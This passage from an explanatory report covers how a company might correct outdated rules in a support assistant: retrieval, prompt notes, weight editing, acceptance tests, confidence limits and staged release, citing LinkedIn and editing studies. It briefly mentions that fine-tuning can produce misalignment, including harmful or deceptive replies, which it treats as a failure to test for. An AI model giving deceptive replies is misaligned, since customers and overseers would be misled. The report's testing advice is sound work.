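In nine of the 18 remaining errors, the assistant gives the old rule even though the new one is in its prompt. This error is more common when the old text is also still there. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B outdated material with a correction beside it. On questions that required two facts, the model used the correction only about a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time when there were 512 revisions. It had answered all of these questions correctly from fully corrected text.

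When the correction named the question it applied to, the model used it more than nine times out of ten. But it used false corrections in this form almost as often. The company should therefore delete the 30-day rule instead of adding a note beside it, and control who can write updates.

LinkedIn's support assistant works similarly. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, write that they avoided fine-tuning because support knowledge changes too quickly for retraining. Each time they refresh the help articles, they direct searches to the latest set, so older versions no longer appear. They keep the old sets in case they need to restore one.

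Editing the 200 rules into the weights would be quick, but the edits might not work. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that 200 edits took about 15 minutes in one model and 29 in another, though these models generate text differently from most chatbots. He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, tested ten editing methods with 10 to 100 edits. None did well on all four of their measures, and most got sharply worse as edits accumulated. For minor updates, they recommend putting the relevant facts in the prompt instead of editing the weights. Product rules are also harder to edit than simple facts because they often include conditions and exceptions.

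### The acceptance test

Before releasing a correction, the company should test it on more than the questions that revealed the errors. The table uses the Tarn rule and assumes that no other coffee machine has a 14-day limit.

| What to test | Example | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased questions | "How long do I have to send back a Tarn I've opened?" | Right only when the wording matches the rulebook or training text |
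| Reversed questions | "Which coffee machine has a 14-day return limit?" | Names another machine or can't answer |
| The fact as one step | "My Tarn came on 1 March and I've opened it. Can I return it on 20 March?" | Knows the 14-day limit but says yes |
| Rejecting the old answer | "I have 30 days to return it, right?" | Agrees, despite giving 14 days when asked directly |
| Held-out facts | Other rules and general facts that the model knew before | New wrong answers or abstentions |
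| General skills | Math, coding and following instructions | Lower scores than before the change |
| Unrelated conduct | Requests that have nothing to do with returns | Harmful or deceptive replies, or mentions of the Tarn where it is irrelevant |

A model can pass a developer's first check and still fail when the same fact is worded differently. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, fine-tuning was nearly perfect on the trained wording of one set of facts but did poorly on paraphrases. If that happens, more varied training text may help.

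Each reversed question needs a single right answer, as in Calderon and colleagues' benchmark. If six machines had a 14-day limit and the question asked which machine has that limit, the test would mark an assistant wrong for correctly naming one of the five that aren't in the answer key.

The third row shows whether the model can use the fact in a task. Developers can adapt existing tests for this. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) uses one called MQuAKE-Remastered, which measures whether an updated fact carries through a chain of linked facts.

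Testing with questions that suggest the old answer is especially important after training, because a model may accept both versions, as Davidson and colleagues found. Customers are also likely to suggest the old answer, since they may remember the previous rule or have an old leaflet. The test should also include questions that suggest the right answer, because otherwise an assistant that disagreed with every suggestion would pass.

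To test the model on held-out facts, the company can follow Kaplan and colleagues' design, which includes training a second copy of the model only on known facts. If both copies lose the same facts, training on the new facts probably didn't cause the loss.

The last three rows also apply to retrieval, even though retrieval leaves the weights unchanged. Abonizio and colleagues added retrieved news to the prompts for seven unrelated tests. This lowered scores more than almost all of their training methods did, probably because the irrelevant text interfered with the model's answers. The company should therefore run these tests with the search tool switched on. Tests of unrelated conduct matter most after fine-tuning, since training a model to contradict what it represents as true may cause misalignment.

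### How much a test can prove

A test with no failures can still miss damage. If the true damage rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen facts all survive is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit on the damage rate at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/*n*. If 300 facts all survive, that limit is just under 1%.

| Facts tested | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
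|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

If the model knew a million similar facts, it could have passed the test with a damage rate just under 1% and still lost almost 10,000 of them. The company can avoid this uncertainty for its own rulebook by testing all 1,800 rules that the assistant got right before, but it can only sample the model's general knowledge.

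The limit also applies only to the kind of facts sampled. New facts tend to do the most damage to facts about similar things, so a test on 300 capital cities would reveal little about other coffee machines. A better test would cover 300 closely related facts and 300 general ones, with the results reported separately.

Testing a correction repeatedly on the same questions can't replace testing it on new ones. In Wang and colleagues' offline test, LinkedIn's full system hallucinated in less than 0.1% of answers, compared with 4.8% to 6.2% for simpler retrieval systems. The test used 100 support conversations, each run several times. Runs of the same conversation share a question and often the same articles, so they don't provide independent evidence. Even if the system made no errors in any of the 100 conversations, that would only show that its error rate across similar conversations was below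 about 3%.

Detecting rare failures requires far larger tests. To show with 95% confidence that harmful replies occur in fewer than one in 10,000 unrelated requests, a developer would need about 30,000 varied requests with no failures. Some failures will also occur by chance, because a model doesn't always answer the same request the same way. The developer can measure this variation by running the unchanged model through the test twice and counting the answers that differ.

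### Why the checker needs its own evidence

If the corrector and the checker use the same source, they share its mistakes. Suppose the rulebook is wrong about four of the 200 rules. The assistant copies the errors, and a checker with the same rulebook approves all four. A second source, such as the system that issues refunds, should expose most of them, unless it has the same errors.

A judge can still miss errors when it is a different model from the one being checked, if both rely on the same sources. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write LinkedIn's answers and GPT-4.1 to judge them, which reduces the risk that a model will approve answers because they resemble its own. But the judge counted a claim as hallucinated only if the retrieved articles didn't support it, so it could accept a wrong answer based on an outdated article. Such a judge is useful for finding invented claims,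 but the company would still need people or separate records to confirm that the rules in the articles are correct.

Two documents may not be independent either. If the company's website copied its return policy from the rulebook, the two will agree even when both are wrong. For rules where a mistake could do the most harm, an employee should confirm the answer with whoever set the rule.

The test questions should also come from a different source from the training text. Abonizio and colleagues suspected that some of their scores were too high because GPT-4o had written both the test questions and some of the practice questions. When they removed the practice questions, accuracy fell more with training text written by GPT-4o than with text written by Llama 2. The company should have staff write the acceptance questions from real customer requests before anyone creates training data, and should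 keep those questions out of the training set.

The automatic judge also needs testing against human labels. On a sample of 100 LinkedIn support chats, the full automatic evaluation agreed with human labels 87% of the time. Agreement fell to 76% without the check that the articles supported the answer, and to 67% when the judge gave only one overall score. An evaluation that disagrees with human labels on 13% of chats can't by itself establish that a system's error rate is below 1%.

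### Releasing the correction

Even a thorough test can miss problems that appear with real customers, so the company should release the correction to a small share of customers first. LinkedIn starts major changes in new, low-traffic services and returns to the previous version if its safeguards fail. Errors once got into the search index, and rebuilding it would have taken hours. Engineers instead redirected questions to articles they knew to be safe, which cut the recovery time to minutes.

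In a two-week trial with live traffic, LinkedIn's new system raised the share of questions that users resolved without staff help by 9 percentage points. The trial changed the prompts, retrieval and evaluation together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A customer who believes a wrong answer may also stop asking for help, so the company should check a random sample of finished conversations against its own records. It should repeat the acceptance test whenever it changes the rulebook, the search tool or the model.
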